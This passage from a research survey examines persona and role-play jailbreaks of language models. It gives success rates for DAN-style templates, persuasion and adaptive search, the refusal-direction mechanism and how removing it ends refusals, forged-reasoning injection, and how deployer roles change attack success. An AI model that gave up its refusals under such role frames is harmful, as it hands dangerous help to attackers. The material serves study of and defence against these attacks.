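The 2023 personas still work on some fairly recent open models. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of persona and question from the dataset and obtained harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested. Without the persona, the rates were 0.5% to 4.5%. Their grader agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers. The rates with the persona are higher than GPT-4's in 2023, but this doesn't show that models have become more vulnerable, because the target models and the grader both changed. The dataset's weakness also affects these results, since many of the harmful answers are opinions that came with the persona.

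*SoK*, by Xu and colleagues, compared 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025 and found large differences between developers. The average success rate was 59.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 16.8% on o1-mini and 23.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it was 61.6% on DeepSeek-V3 and 61.8% on Qwen3-235B, so newer models are not safer as a rule. A model with a low average can also be vulnerable to a particular attack. One attack, which disguises a harmful request as a harmless task, succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet 79.5% of the time. None of the 13 attacks consists only of assigning a persona.

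*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the largest recent test that includes a persona jailbreak. The test covers three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) and 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five language models from different companies judged it harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
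|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, including DAN-style role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One-shot persuasion, including role-play | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Automated search that adapts to the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row pools the role-play template with five others, which use techniques such as encoding the request or splitting it up, but the results still show that a copied role-play prompt is close to useless against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful answers in this row. Even if the DAN-style prompt had caused all of them, it would have succeeded on about 1% of the 7,826 requests. The equivalent upper limit for Fable 5 is 0.2%.

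The persuasion row is harder to interpret because it mixes role-play with appeals to authority and hypothetical scenarios. Many of the successful requests gave a plausible professional reason, such as a compliance team wanting to model fraud, which can be done without assigning the model a persona. The increase from 0.42% for Fable 5 to 7.63% for Fable 5.1 shows that resistance to this kind of framing can weaken from one release to the next. But Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

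Some of the differences in the third row come from empty replies. Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to 56.1% of the persuasion and search prompts combined, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Counting only the prompts each model answered, the success rates for search were nearly equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8, but the gap for persuasion remained, at 0.7% and 3.1%.

The ranking also depends on how many judges must agree. Fable 5.1 is the least robust of the three when at least three judges must call an answer harmful, but Opus 4.8 is slightly worse when one judge is enough. Searching for refusal phrases would have misclassified many of these answers. In a sample from Fable 5.1 that Franco read by hand, about a fifth of the confirmed cases opened with refusing, defensive or educational language and then supplied what the attacker wanted.

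Static personas like those from 2023 have therefore lost most of their effectiveness against at least two of Anthropic's recent models, but they still work against several open models. It is unknown how much personas contribute to the attacks that still succeed. The adaptive search can assign a persona whenever that helps, and Franco reports results by type of attack and harm, not by whether the successful prompt contained a persona.

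## How a role frame displaces a refusal

A model applying its safety policy bases its answer on whether it should respond to the request at all. A role frame is wording that fixes who is speaking, and it makes the answer depend on what that speaker would say. This changes the grammar and form of the answer, since "I" now refers to someone else, but nobody has given a reason why the content is acceptable.

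If a deployer tells a model to answer as a gruff sea captain and a user asks for something harmful, the model's standard refusal, in which an AI assistant apologises and declines, would be out of character. The role therefore makes that wording less likely. The model could still refuse in the captain's voice, but whether it does depends on its training.

Attackers often give the model a reason to comply, such as a claim that the rules do not apply. But Collu and colleagues' criminal biographies worked without that claim, so explicit permission isn't necessary. A demand about the form of the answer may work even without a character. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) links a loss of refusals to making a model answer with a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test.

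There are four main explanations for how a role frame displaces a refusal, two of which researchers developed for other kinds of attack. Each has to account for what happens inside a model between reading a harmful request and starting to answer it.

### The refusal direction

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates in turn. Researchers treat this list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to a concept or behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

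They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction, just before the answer begins. For each layer and each of these tokens, they subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

This produced many candidate directions. The researchers tested them on separate instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

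Removing that direction, by deleting the part of every activation that points along it, stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of answers that a classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

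The "refusal direction" is named for its effect, and Arditi and colleagues caution that it may represent something else, such as harm or danger. They also found that harmful instructions already produced activations along this direction in four base models, which do not refuse requests. Pre-training therefore probably teaches a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and post-training connects this distinction to refusal. A role frame could weaken that connection while leaving the model able to recognize harmful requests.

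Later work complicates the idea that refusal has a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities, and finds a distinct direction for each. But pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a more relevant finding from 2025. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness, at the instruction, and a separate one for refusal, at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction in place.

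### Where role-play weakens the signal

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, applied this approach to role-play. They wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic and grammatical form, and put both into four role-play prompts with settings such as military intelligence or historical analysis. Across four open models and two sets of requests, refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without the role-play and from 0% to 10.4% with it.

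The researchers then measured how much of the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests remained during role-play, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (as strong as before). In the later layers of three models, the score for requests that the models no longer refused was 0.75–0.80 at the request itself but only 0.09–0.14 at the tokens that open the answer. For requests that the models still refused, the score at those opening tokens was 0.26–0.30. So the models still represented the harmful request as different, but much less of the difference was present where the answer began. Most of it disappeared there even when the models refused, which suggests that role-play weakens the signal generally and that models can still refuse when only a fraction of it remains.

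Restoring the missing difference brought refusals back, in some settings for every request. This is evidence that losing the difference caused the drop in refusals, although the researchers tested the repair on the same requests they had used to design it. Another problem is that the role-play prompts for Llama and Qwen lacked a short system message that the plain requests had. Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition, so the missing message probably doesn't explain the result.

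A separate experiment kept the system message constant and varied the parts of the role-play prompt. The persona had the smallest effect. Adding task instructions to a scenario raised harmful compliance by an average of 53.7 percentage points, and adding a scenario to task instructions raised it by 38.4 points. Adding a persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points. This may understate the effect of a persona alone, because the other two parts had already removed many of the refusals. The parts also overlap, since a scenario conveys something about who is speaking.

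Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for a switch between analysing an activity and carrying it out, which is close to the change a role frame is supposed to make. In Llama 3.1 8B, they copied the outputs of a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) from one kind of prompt to the other, and harmful compliance changed by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But copying between two differently worded analysis prompts also changed harmful compliance, so they could not identify a stable distinction between analysing and acting.

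### Competing objectives

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When a prompt brings these aims into conflict, the model sometimes complies instead of refusing. In their reading, the "Do Anything Now" prompt exploits instruction training by giving many directions for playing a character. It also exploits pre-training by telling the model to begin its answers with the character's name, because text that starts as one speaker's line seldom turns into another speaker's refusal.

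"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that the conflict between safety and a model's other objectives is built into training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose method was the basis for GPT-4's, with an objective that included a penalty for moving too far from the base model and a term for predicting ordinary text. Safety training therefore has to trade refusals against both. A larger model trained in the same way would face the same trade-off.

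If this explanation is correct, an attack's success should depend on what its instructions demand. Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests on GPT-4. It answered eight (25%) when instructions discouraged the usual language of refusal, and none when those instructions were reversed. It answered seven (22%) when told to begin with an agreeable phrase, and two (6%) when told to begin with a neutral greeting. Given these counts, the first comparison is more convincing than the second.

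The authority of the instructions also mattered. One persona prompt never worked on GPT-4 when placed in the user's message, but it worked for 53% of requests when used as the system prompt. We would expect this from competing objectives if training gives more weight to the deployer's instructions than to the user's.

It is less clear whether a model that follows instructions better is also easier to attack. The most effective role-play prompt succeeded for 97% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on the more capable GPT-4. But GPT-4 also had more safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of following instructions better.

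### Mismatched generalisation

Pre-training covers a much wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow some kinds of request that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' clearest example is a request in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read it, but its safety training probably included few such requests.

Applied to personas, the idea is that models learned to refuse mostly in the default assistant's voice, and that the habit carries over imperfectly to other voices. This extends the original argument, since Wei and colleagues attribute role-play attacks mainly to competing objectives. If it is right, training a model on harmful role-play should help against similar prompts but may not help against unfamiliar ones.

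In a 2023 test by Wei and colleagues, every role-play attack on Anthropic's Claude v1.3 failed. Anthropic had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless request when it came with one of these role-play prompts, so it seems to have learned to reject the type of prompt without assessing the request inside. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks still worked.

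*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation for newer models. It argues that models overfit to the patterns in their safety training, and tests this by combining attack techniques that a model can resist individually.

Unlike encoded requests, persona attacks leave the request in plain language. A model could miss the harm in an encoded request because it has not learned to look for it there. Chowdhury and colleagues' results make this explanation unlikely for role-play, where most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests survives at the request. If refusals generalise badly to personas, the connection between recognising harm and refusing is probably what fails.

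### Character inference

Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play, in which the context narrows the range of likely speakers, suggests a third explanation. A formula expresses it:

P(answer | request, context) = Σₖ P(k | context) × P(answer | request, k)

Here k stands for a possible character. The first factor on the right is the weight the context gives that character, and the second is the probability that the character would give this answer. The probability of the answer is the sum of these products over all characters. A persona prompt changes the weights. If weight moves from a character who would refuse to one who would comply, the refusal becomes less likely, even though neither character has changed.

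Bayes' rule shows how the weights change. For two characters, the Assistant (A) and a villain (V):

log [P(V | context) / P(A | context)] = log [P(V) / P(A)] + log [P(context | V) / P(context | A)]

The first term on the right is the starting position, which post-training weights heavily towards the Assistant. The second is the evidence from the context, including any description of the villain and each earlier reply in the villain's voice. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) uses a model of this kind with two "modes", safe and harmful, in place of characters. The paper covers attacks that put example exchanges in the context, so it supports the mathematics more than the application to personas.

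The formula also simplifies by assuming that once the character is known, the rest of the context has no further effect on the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues found that task instructions matter more than the persona, which counts against this assumption unless the instructions are also evidence about the character. Almost anything in a prompt could be such evidence, so the explanation is hard to refute.

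Character inference predicts that a harmful character will answer when the prompt fits it. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models trained to have an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character. In its main example, an ordinary model refuses a malicious question asked directly, while the evil model answers the same request in a prompt that suits its character. The prompts were meant to bring out a trait without explicitly asking the model to break its rules. The result fits the prediction, but these characters were created by training, whereas an attacker who assigns a persona to an ordinary model has only a prompt.

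In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B's activations under two sets of system prompts, one telling it to be compliant and the other telling it the opposite. The comparison gave them a "compliant persona" direction. Adding this direction reduced refusals on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen2.5 7B, refusals fell less, from 69.0% to 31.9%. The persona direction was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so adding it did not simply subtract refusal. It was also nearly at right angles to the Assistant axis, so adding it was not equivalent to moving the model away from the Assistant persona.

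Removing the persona direction brought Llama's refusals back to 96.8%, whereas removing a random direction had no effect. However, Zhong and Li removed the persona direction at the same layer where they had just added it, which largely undid their own change. Removing it two layers later restored refusals to 85.9%, which is better evidence that the persona itself was suppressing them.

Two other details limit what the experiment shows about personas. With the direction added, 56.2% of Llama's outputs were degenerate, a category that includes incoherent text. The questions used to find the direction also included requests for plain facts without warnings or caveats, so the "persona" may partly represent obedience. If it does, the experiment cannot separate character inference from competing objectives.

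The result was different when a role-play prompt replaced the added direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 79.5% when the researchers only removed the persona direction, 38.0% when they only strengthened refusal, and 17.5% when they did both. Removing the persona direction did not by itself restore refusals, perhaps because the rest of the prompt still encouraged an answer. The study focuses on models without the usual transformer architecture, and the persona and refusal directions were related differently in the transformers it examined, so this result may not apply to most chat models.

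### Role perception by style

The fourth explanation comes from work on prompt injection, where a model must decide whose text it is reading. Ye and colleagues propose that models judge this largely by how the text sounds. They found that text written in the style of reasoning registers as reasoning even without its label, though this finding depends on a method that separates style from label.

In ordinary conversations, role labels and content are correlated, so a classifier trained on those conversations could learn either. Ye and colleagues instead took passages of web text and wrapped each one in five labels in turn: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to identify the label from the model's activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could not use their content to tell the labels apart.

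The probe nevertheless responded to style when the researchers applied it to real conversations. When they relabelled reasoning-style text as user text, the probe still gave it an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and 2% of being user text. They repeated the test on four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, using messages from 200 conversations. User messages relabelled as tool output still scored 76–88% as user text.

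They also built an attack that presents forged reasoning as if it were the model's own. Rewriting the forgeries in a neutral style, with the same argument, reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%. In this attack, at least, the apparent speaker mattered more than the quality of the argument. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

The probe's scores predicted whether an attempt would succeed before the model had written anything. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% for the forgeries that scored lowest as reasoning to 90% for those that scored highest. These attempts included both the original and the rewritten forgeries, so part of the trend repeats the earlier comparison. A test on agents avoided this problem by keeping a hidden command fixed and varying only the text around it. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as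 the command scored higher as user text.

All of this concerns conversational roles rather than personas, so it applies to persona attacks only by analogy. If a model recognises its own reasoning by style, it may also recognise the Assistant by style. Refusals tied to that style would then weaken when a persona changes it. The persona prompt tested on GPT-4 worked as a system prompt but failed in the user's message, which conflicts with the strongest form of this explanation, that models identify roles by style alone and ignore labels. However, the two versions also arranged the text differently, and GPT-4 is much older than the models Ye and colleagues examined.

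### Evidence that separates the explanations

Some of the most striking results fit all four explanations. The refusal direction shows how a model's refusal can fail, but not why a role frame makes it fail. A weaker refusal signal at the start of the answer could result from a conflict with other instructions, an unfamiliar voice, a different inferred character or a change in style. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations could be used to predict whether a fixed attack would succeed under different personas, which also fits all four explanations.

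The explanations differ more clearly in what should restore refusals while a role frame is in place:

| Explanation | Change that should restore refusals |
|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Weaker or reversed instructions, with the same character |
| Mismatched generalisation | Training the model to refuse in many voices |
| Character inference | A character whose values rule out the answer |
| Role perception by style | The Assistant's usual style, with the same character |

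The most direct evidence is for competing objectives. Reversing the instructions removed the effect in Wei and colleagues' experiment, and task instructions made the largest difference in Chowdhury and colleagues'. But instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because in the jailbreak that Yu and colleagues analysed part by part, calling the character immoral mattered about as much as stating that it never refused. A description of someone's morals is not an instruction to comply, so this result favours character inference as a second cause.

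Park, Kim and colleagues' study also gives some support to the character inference explanation over the style explanation. When they reworded their persona descriptions, the personas kept the same order from most to least vulnerable, which suggests that meaning mattered more than wording. Style may still have an effect, since a reworded description can lead the model to write in the same voice. A better test would keep the character's values fixed and vary only how the character speaks.

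Mismatched generalisation has less direct support for personas, because Claude v1.3's training is known only indirectly and the model also refused harmless role-play. It is compatible with character inference. In the formula, character inference concerns the weight of each character, while mismatched generalisation concerns how often a character other than the Assistant refuses. The two predict different responses from a conscientious persona, such as a doctor who would never help to poison anyone. The model should refuse if it infers the doctor's values along with the doctor's voice, but it may answer if it learned to refuse mainly as the Assistant.

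## Ordinary roles that change how well attacks work

Most roles in system prompts have nothing to do with safety. A deployer who wants a translation tool tells the model that it is a translator, probably without considering how this affects refusals. Park, Kim and colleagues tested whether such harmless roles change how well an existing jailbreak works. They use "operational state" to mean the condition that the context before a request puts a model in. Earlier conversation can also affect this state, but they varied only the system prompt.

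In most persona attacks the attacker writes the persona. In this study the attacker's text stayed the same and only the deployer's text changed.

### One attack in six states

The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna families. They used three published attacks (PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN) on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. Each attack first produced its text against the model without a persona. The researchers then sent the same text to the model under five system prompts, each describing a person with a high level of one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

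The models always output the most probable token, so random sampling could not explain differences between roles. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

Without an attack, none of the harmful requests succeeded in any state. With an attack, at least one role raised the attack success rate above the default in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. Two models show how much the effect varied:

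| Model and attack | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, PAIR | 4% | 2% | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, LAA | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN | 16% | 16% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR | 4% | 8% | 8% | 6% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LAA | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN | 54% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 2% | 48% |

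The count of 18 makes the effect look more one-sided than it was, because it includes only the worst of five roles each time. In half of the 18 cases, the increase was 4 points or less, which is one or two requests out of 50. Across all 105 combinations of model, attack and role, the role raised the success rate in 52, lowered it in 33 and left it unchanged in 20. But the largest changes are much too big to be noise. Under LAA, the conscientious role raised the number of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B from one to 29. Under AutoDAN, the agreeable role reduced the number from Llama 3.1 8B from 27 to one.

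The role mattered mainly when the model answered, and an attacker who knew it in advance would have gained little. When Park and colleagues prepared the LAA attack against a model already in its role, success rates changed by at most 12 percentage points, and the attack text was identical for about 80% of requests.

### The same trait can help or harm

The conscientious role, which describes someone cautious who thinks about the consequences of their actions, added 56 points to LAA's success rate on Llama 2 7B, although a deployer might expect it to improve safety. It added nothing to AutoDAN's success rate. For PAIR, the paper's text reports an increase of 4 points, but its table shows a fall from 4% to 2%. Whichever is correct, a deployer who had tested the role only against PAIR and AutoDAN would have thought it harmless and missed the large increase for LAA.

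An earlier paper, *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (2024), linked susceptibility to particular traits, arguing, for instance, that models with a stronger "feeling" trait are more accommodating and therefore easier to jailbreak. Park and colleagues dispute that a trait has a fixed effect. Extraversion, which might also seem accommodating, reduced LAA's success rate from 90% to 38% on Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 2% to 16% on Llama 2 7B.

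Agreeableness looks like the best candidate for a safe trait. Averaged over the 21 combinations, the attack success rate with the agreeable prompt was about five points below the default. But nearly all of this difference comes from Llama 3.1 8B, and without that model the difference is less than one point. The agreeable prompt also tells the model to be a moral compass, so it is more relevant to safety than the paper's description of the roles suggests.

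Park and colleagues suggest that safety training may not carry over evenly from a model's default state to other states. This would explain why attacks worked better under some roles, but not the large improvements in Llama 3.1 8B. If they are right, one remedy is to train models to refuse in the same way whatever persona they are given, which Li, Wen and colleagues have tried.

### Roles that users share

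Personality descriptions are an artificial test, since few deployers would tell a product to be neurotic. Park and colleagues therefore also tested 15 roles from a public collection of user-shared prompts. They removed unsuitable prompts, such as those for generating images, and drew the 15 at random from the remaining 51. They used only the LAA attack, on two sizes of Llama 2.

| Role | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
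|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 2% | 14% |
| Philosophy tutor | 24% | 64% |
| Creative writing coach | 86% | 48% |
| Executive assistant | 10% | 38% |
| Data analyst | 74% | 12% |
| Front-end developer | 68% | 6% |
| Performance engineer | 20% | 4% |

On the 13B model, eleven roles raised the attack success rate, three lowered it and one made no difference. The changes ranged from a 10-point fall for the performance engineer to a 50-point rise for the philosophy tutor. The fall is less certain than the rise, because the number of harmful answers fell only from seven to two for the engineer, but rose from seven to 32 for the tutor.

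On the 7B model, all 15 roles raised the attack success rate, to between 10% and 86%. The rank correlation between the two models' results is close to zero, even though the models belong to the same family, so a deployer could not have used results from one to choose a role for the other.

### What rewording changes

To test whether the trait or the exact wording was responsible, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the five personality prompts and kept ten paraphrases of each. They tested these on Llama 2 13B under LAA. The paraphrases mostly replaced words with synonyms and kept the sentence order, so this was a fairly weak test of whether wording matters.

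| Trait | Original prompt | Average of ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38% | 46.8% |
| Neuroticism | 22% | 36.8% |
| Extraversion | 18% | 34.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 14% | 20.0% |
| Agreeableness | 6% | 18.4% |

The order of the traits stayed the same, and the trait accounted for about 74% of the variation among the 50 paraphrases. The meaning of a role therefore has a fairly consistent effect when the model and attack are fixed.

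But the success rates changed a good deal. The original agreeable prompt lowered the rate from the default 14% to 6%, which a defender could easily have mistaken for a safety benefit. Seven of its ten paraphrases scored above 14%, and one reached 32%, so whether the agreeable role was better or worse than no role depended on the wording.

### Predicting success from hidden states

Park and colleagues also looked for signs of these differences inside the model. They recorded Llama 2 13B's activations at the last input token, just before it began to answer, for 50 requests in each of six states, giving 300 examples. They then trained a linear probe to predict from these activations whether the attack would succeed, holding back a fifth of the examples for testing each time.

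The probe's AUROC was 0.971 to 0.976 at the three depths they tested. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The probe's average score for each state also correlated strongly with that state's attack success rate (r = 0.94).

Both numbers make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Each request appears six times in the data, and splitting the examples by outcome does not keep the six copies together, so the probe may have partly learned which requests succeed easily. The correlation is based on only six averages, and if a probe predicts individual outcomes this well, its averages will almost inevitably follow the success rates.

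The 15 user-shared roles were a harder test for a probe trained only on the personality prompts. Its AUROC was 0.890, and the correlation between its average scores and the roles' success rates fell to 0.61, so the scores accounted for a little over a third of the variation in success rates. Training and testing on the user-shared roles raised the correlation to 0.85. The researchers infer that the probe may partly be recognising features shared by one collection of prompts, such as their common opening phrases.

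The researchers read the activations but did not change them, so these results don't show that the pattern in the activations causes refusals to fail. The pattern could be a side effect of the actual cause. Testing for causation would require intervening, as Zhong and Li did when they removed a persona direction and refusals returned. A probe could still be useful as a warning, since it makes its prediction before the model writes anything.

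### The State Sensitivity Indicator

Because a single success rate hides these differences, Park and colleagues propose a second number, the State Sensitivity Indicator (SSI), to report alongside it:

SSI = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the attack success rate across states)

The success rates are fractions between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, and doubling it keeps the indicator between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the attack worked equally well in every state.

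For Llama 2 7B under LAA, the six success rates are 2%, 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44%. Their mean is 24% and their population standard deviation is 20 percentage points, so the indicator is 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60.

The indicator can differ widely between models with similar default success rates. Under LAA, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have default success rates of 88% and 90%, but indicators of 0.881 and 0.621. The indicator measures only stability, so a model that is always vulnerable also scores well. Vicuna 7B scores 0.977 because LAA succeeded against it 94–98% of the time in every state.

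It also ignores the direction of the change. Llama 2 7B (0.600) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.621) look almost equally sensitive to LAA, but every role made Llama 2 7B more vulnerable and Llama 3.1 8B less vulnerable. A deployer would learn more from the highest success rate in any state, which was 58% for Llama 2 7B and 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### How far the results extend

The largest increase from a personality prompt, the 56 points that the conscientious role added on Llama 2 7B, did not appear on two further sets of requests. When Park and colleagues ran LAA on these, the model gave no harmful answers in any state. They graded the answers by searching for refusal phrases, a method that usually overcounts successes and so is unlikely to explain the zeros. The effect did hold on the full AdvBench set of 520 requests, where the conscientious role raised the success rate from 1.5% to 53.9%. The model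 resisted 67% of the terrorism requests in every state, compared with 12% of the malicious software requests, although there were only 12 terrorism requests.

Other patterns held across all three sets. Under LAA, Llama 2 13B was most vulnerable in the openness role and least vulnerable in the agreeableness role, and the extraversion role gave the lowest success rate on Llama 3.1 8B.

Removing random sampling also affected the results. When the researchers raised the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to the value used in the original LAA paper, Llama 2 7B's default success rate rose from 2% to 20% and the differences between roles narrowed. With AutoDAN, the differences between roles were small without random sampling and grew with it.

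GPT-4's grading is another source of error. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 92 of 100 answers, but missed 13% of the successful attacks. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording a grader's instructions could raise DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers from 13.3% to 37.5%. Park and colleagues used the same instructions for every role, so this problem should affect their comparisons between roles less than their absolute rates.

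### Evidence from newer models

None of the seven models is recent. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested 24 personalities and a neutral assistant on four models, including Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. They used about 380 harmful prompts without adding a jailbreak, so they measured the effect of the role alone. These are their results for some of the roles on three of the models:

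| Role | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 3.3% | 10.7% | 2.8% |
| Agreeable | 2.7% | 7.0% | 10.2% |
| Conscientious | 5.4% | 19.3% | 7.7% |
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.7% | 12.3% | 7.5% |
| Disagreeable | 11.3% | 20.8% | 40.5% |
| Careless | 41.4% | 42.0% | 35.2% |

The models Park and colleagues tested gave no harmful answers without an attack, whatever the role. Li, Yang and colleagues probably got a different result because they included careless, hostile and manipulative personalities, asked some milder questions about subjects such as medication, and used a different grader.

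Their results also qualify the claim that traits have no fixed effect. The personalities ranked in a similar order across the four models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. Personality may therefore have a fairly general effect on how models respond to plain requests, but one that becomes much less predictable when a particular attack is added.

The agreeable role was the only one of the 24 that made Llama and Gemma safer than the neutral assistant did, and no role made Qwen3.5 9B safer. Adding conscientiousness to agreeableness made the results slightly worse on Llama and Gemma.

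A trait can also have opposite effects depending on how the model acquires it. When Li, Yang and colleagues added the conscientious and agreeable traits to Llama 3.1 8B's activations instead of describing them in the prompt, the rate of harmful answers was 81.8%. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a disagreeable persona reduced jailbreak success, with one of the largest reductions on the same Llama model, whereas describing a disagreeable person in the system prompt made that model answer more harmful requests.

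Larger models seem less affected by personas. *Persistent Personas?* tested eight fictional characters on seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models playing a character answered more harmful requests at the start of a conversation, and they also refused more harmless ones. Both differences shrank with model size but remained significant even for Gemini. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability had less effect on refusals as models became more capable, and concluded that earlier work had overestimated persona effects.

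Making more mistakes of both kinds is different from becoming more or less cautious. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. If a model only becomes more cautious, both shares rise and d′ can stay the same. The fictional characters lowered H and raised F, which reduced d′, so models assigned those characters became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

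In their own experiments, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and varied the instructions for handling requests rather than the persona. All 13 refused more readily when the system prompt prioritised refusing than when it prioritised answering, while changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. The newest models are therefore still sensitive to the system prompt, although the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on only about 30 requests each and did not use jailbreaks.

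## Giving the answering model a safe role

Park, Kim and colleagues found that a role a deployer chose for some other purpose can make the same attack much more or much less effective. A defender wants a role that reliably makes attacks fail. The easiest way to try one is to put it in the answering model's system prompt, because this requires no training and no second model.

### Early tests of good and bad personas

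In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 personas through its system prompt. Most were historical figures, but a few were bare descriptions such as "a good person" and "a bad person". The researchers mostly asked for negative comments about countries, religions, professions and other subjects, and sampled five answers for each combination of persona and subject. They recorded how often the model answered, scored the answers from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, an automatic measure of toxicity, and kept the highest score. In a second test, the model continued phrases from a standard dataset.

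| Persona | Chance of answering | Toxicity of comments | Toxicity of continued phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 17% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 38% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 96% | 0.62 | 0.42 |

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that positive personas give only limited protection. The study's results partly support that. The good persona nearly halved the toxicity of the comments, but toxicity was already very low without a persona. The good persona made no difference to the continued phrases, and the model agreed to comment slightly more often with it. (A figure caption in the 2023 paper puts the good persona's toxicity above 0.5, but the paper's text and table both contradict it.) The study used no jailbreaks, so it can't show whether a good persona helps against an attack.

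The model refused less often when playing respectable characters than as the default Assistant, which is more worrying for defenders. As Nelson Mandela, it answered 42% of the time, compared with 13% without a persona, although its comments were hardly more toxic. The system prompt told the model to copy the persona's style and choice of words, but did not mention the persona's values. The higher answer rate fits mismatched generalisation, in which using any voice other than the Assistant's makes the model refuse less often, however admirable the character.

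The persona's values also mattered. Deshpande and colleagues asked a related OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad", and the personas it rated more likely to be bad tended to make more toxic comments (r = 0.7).

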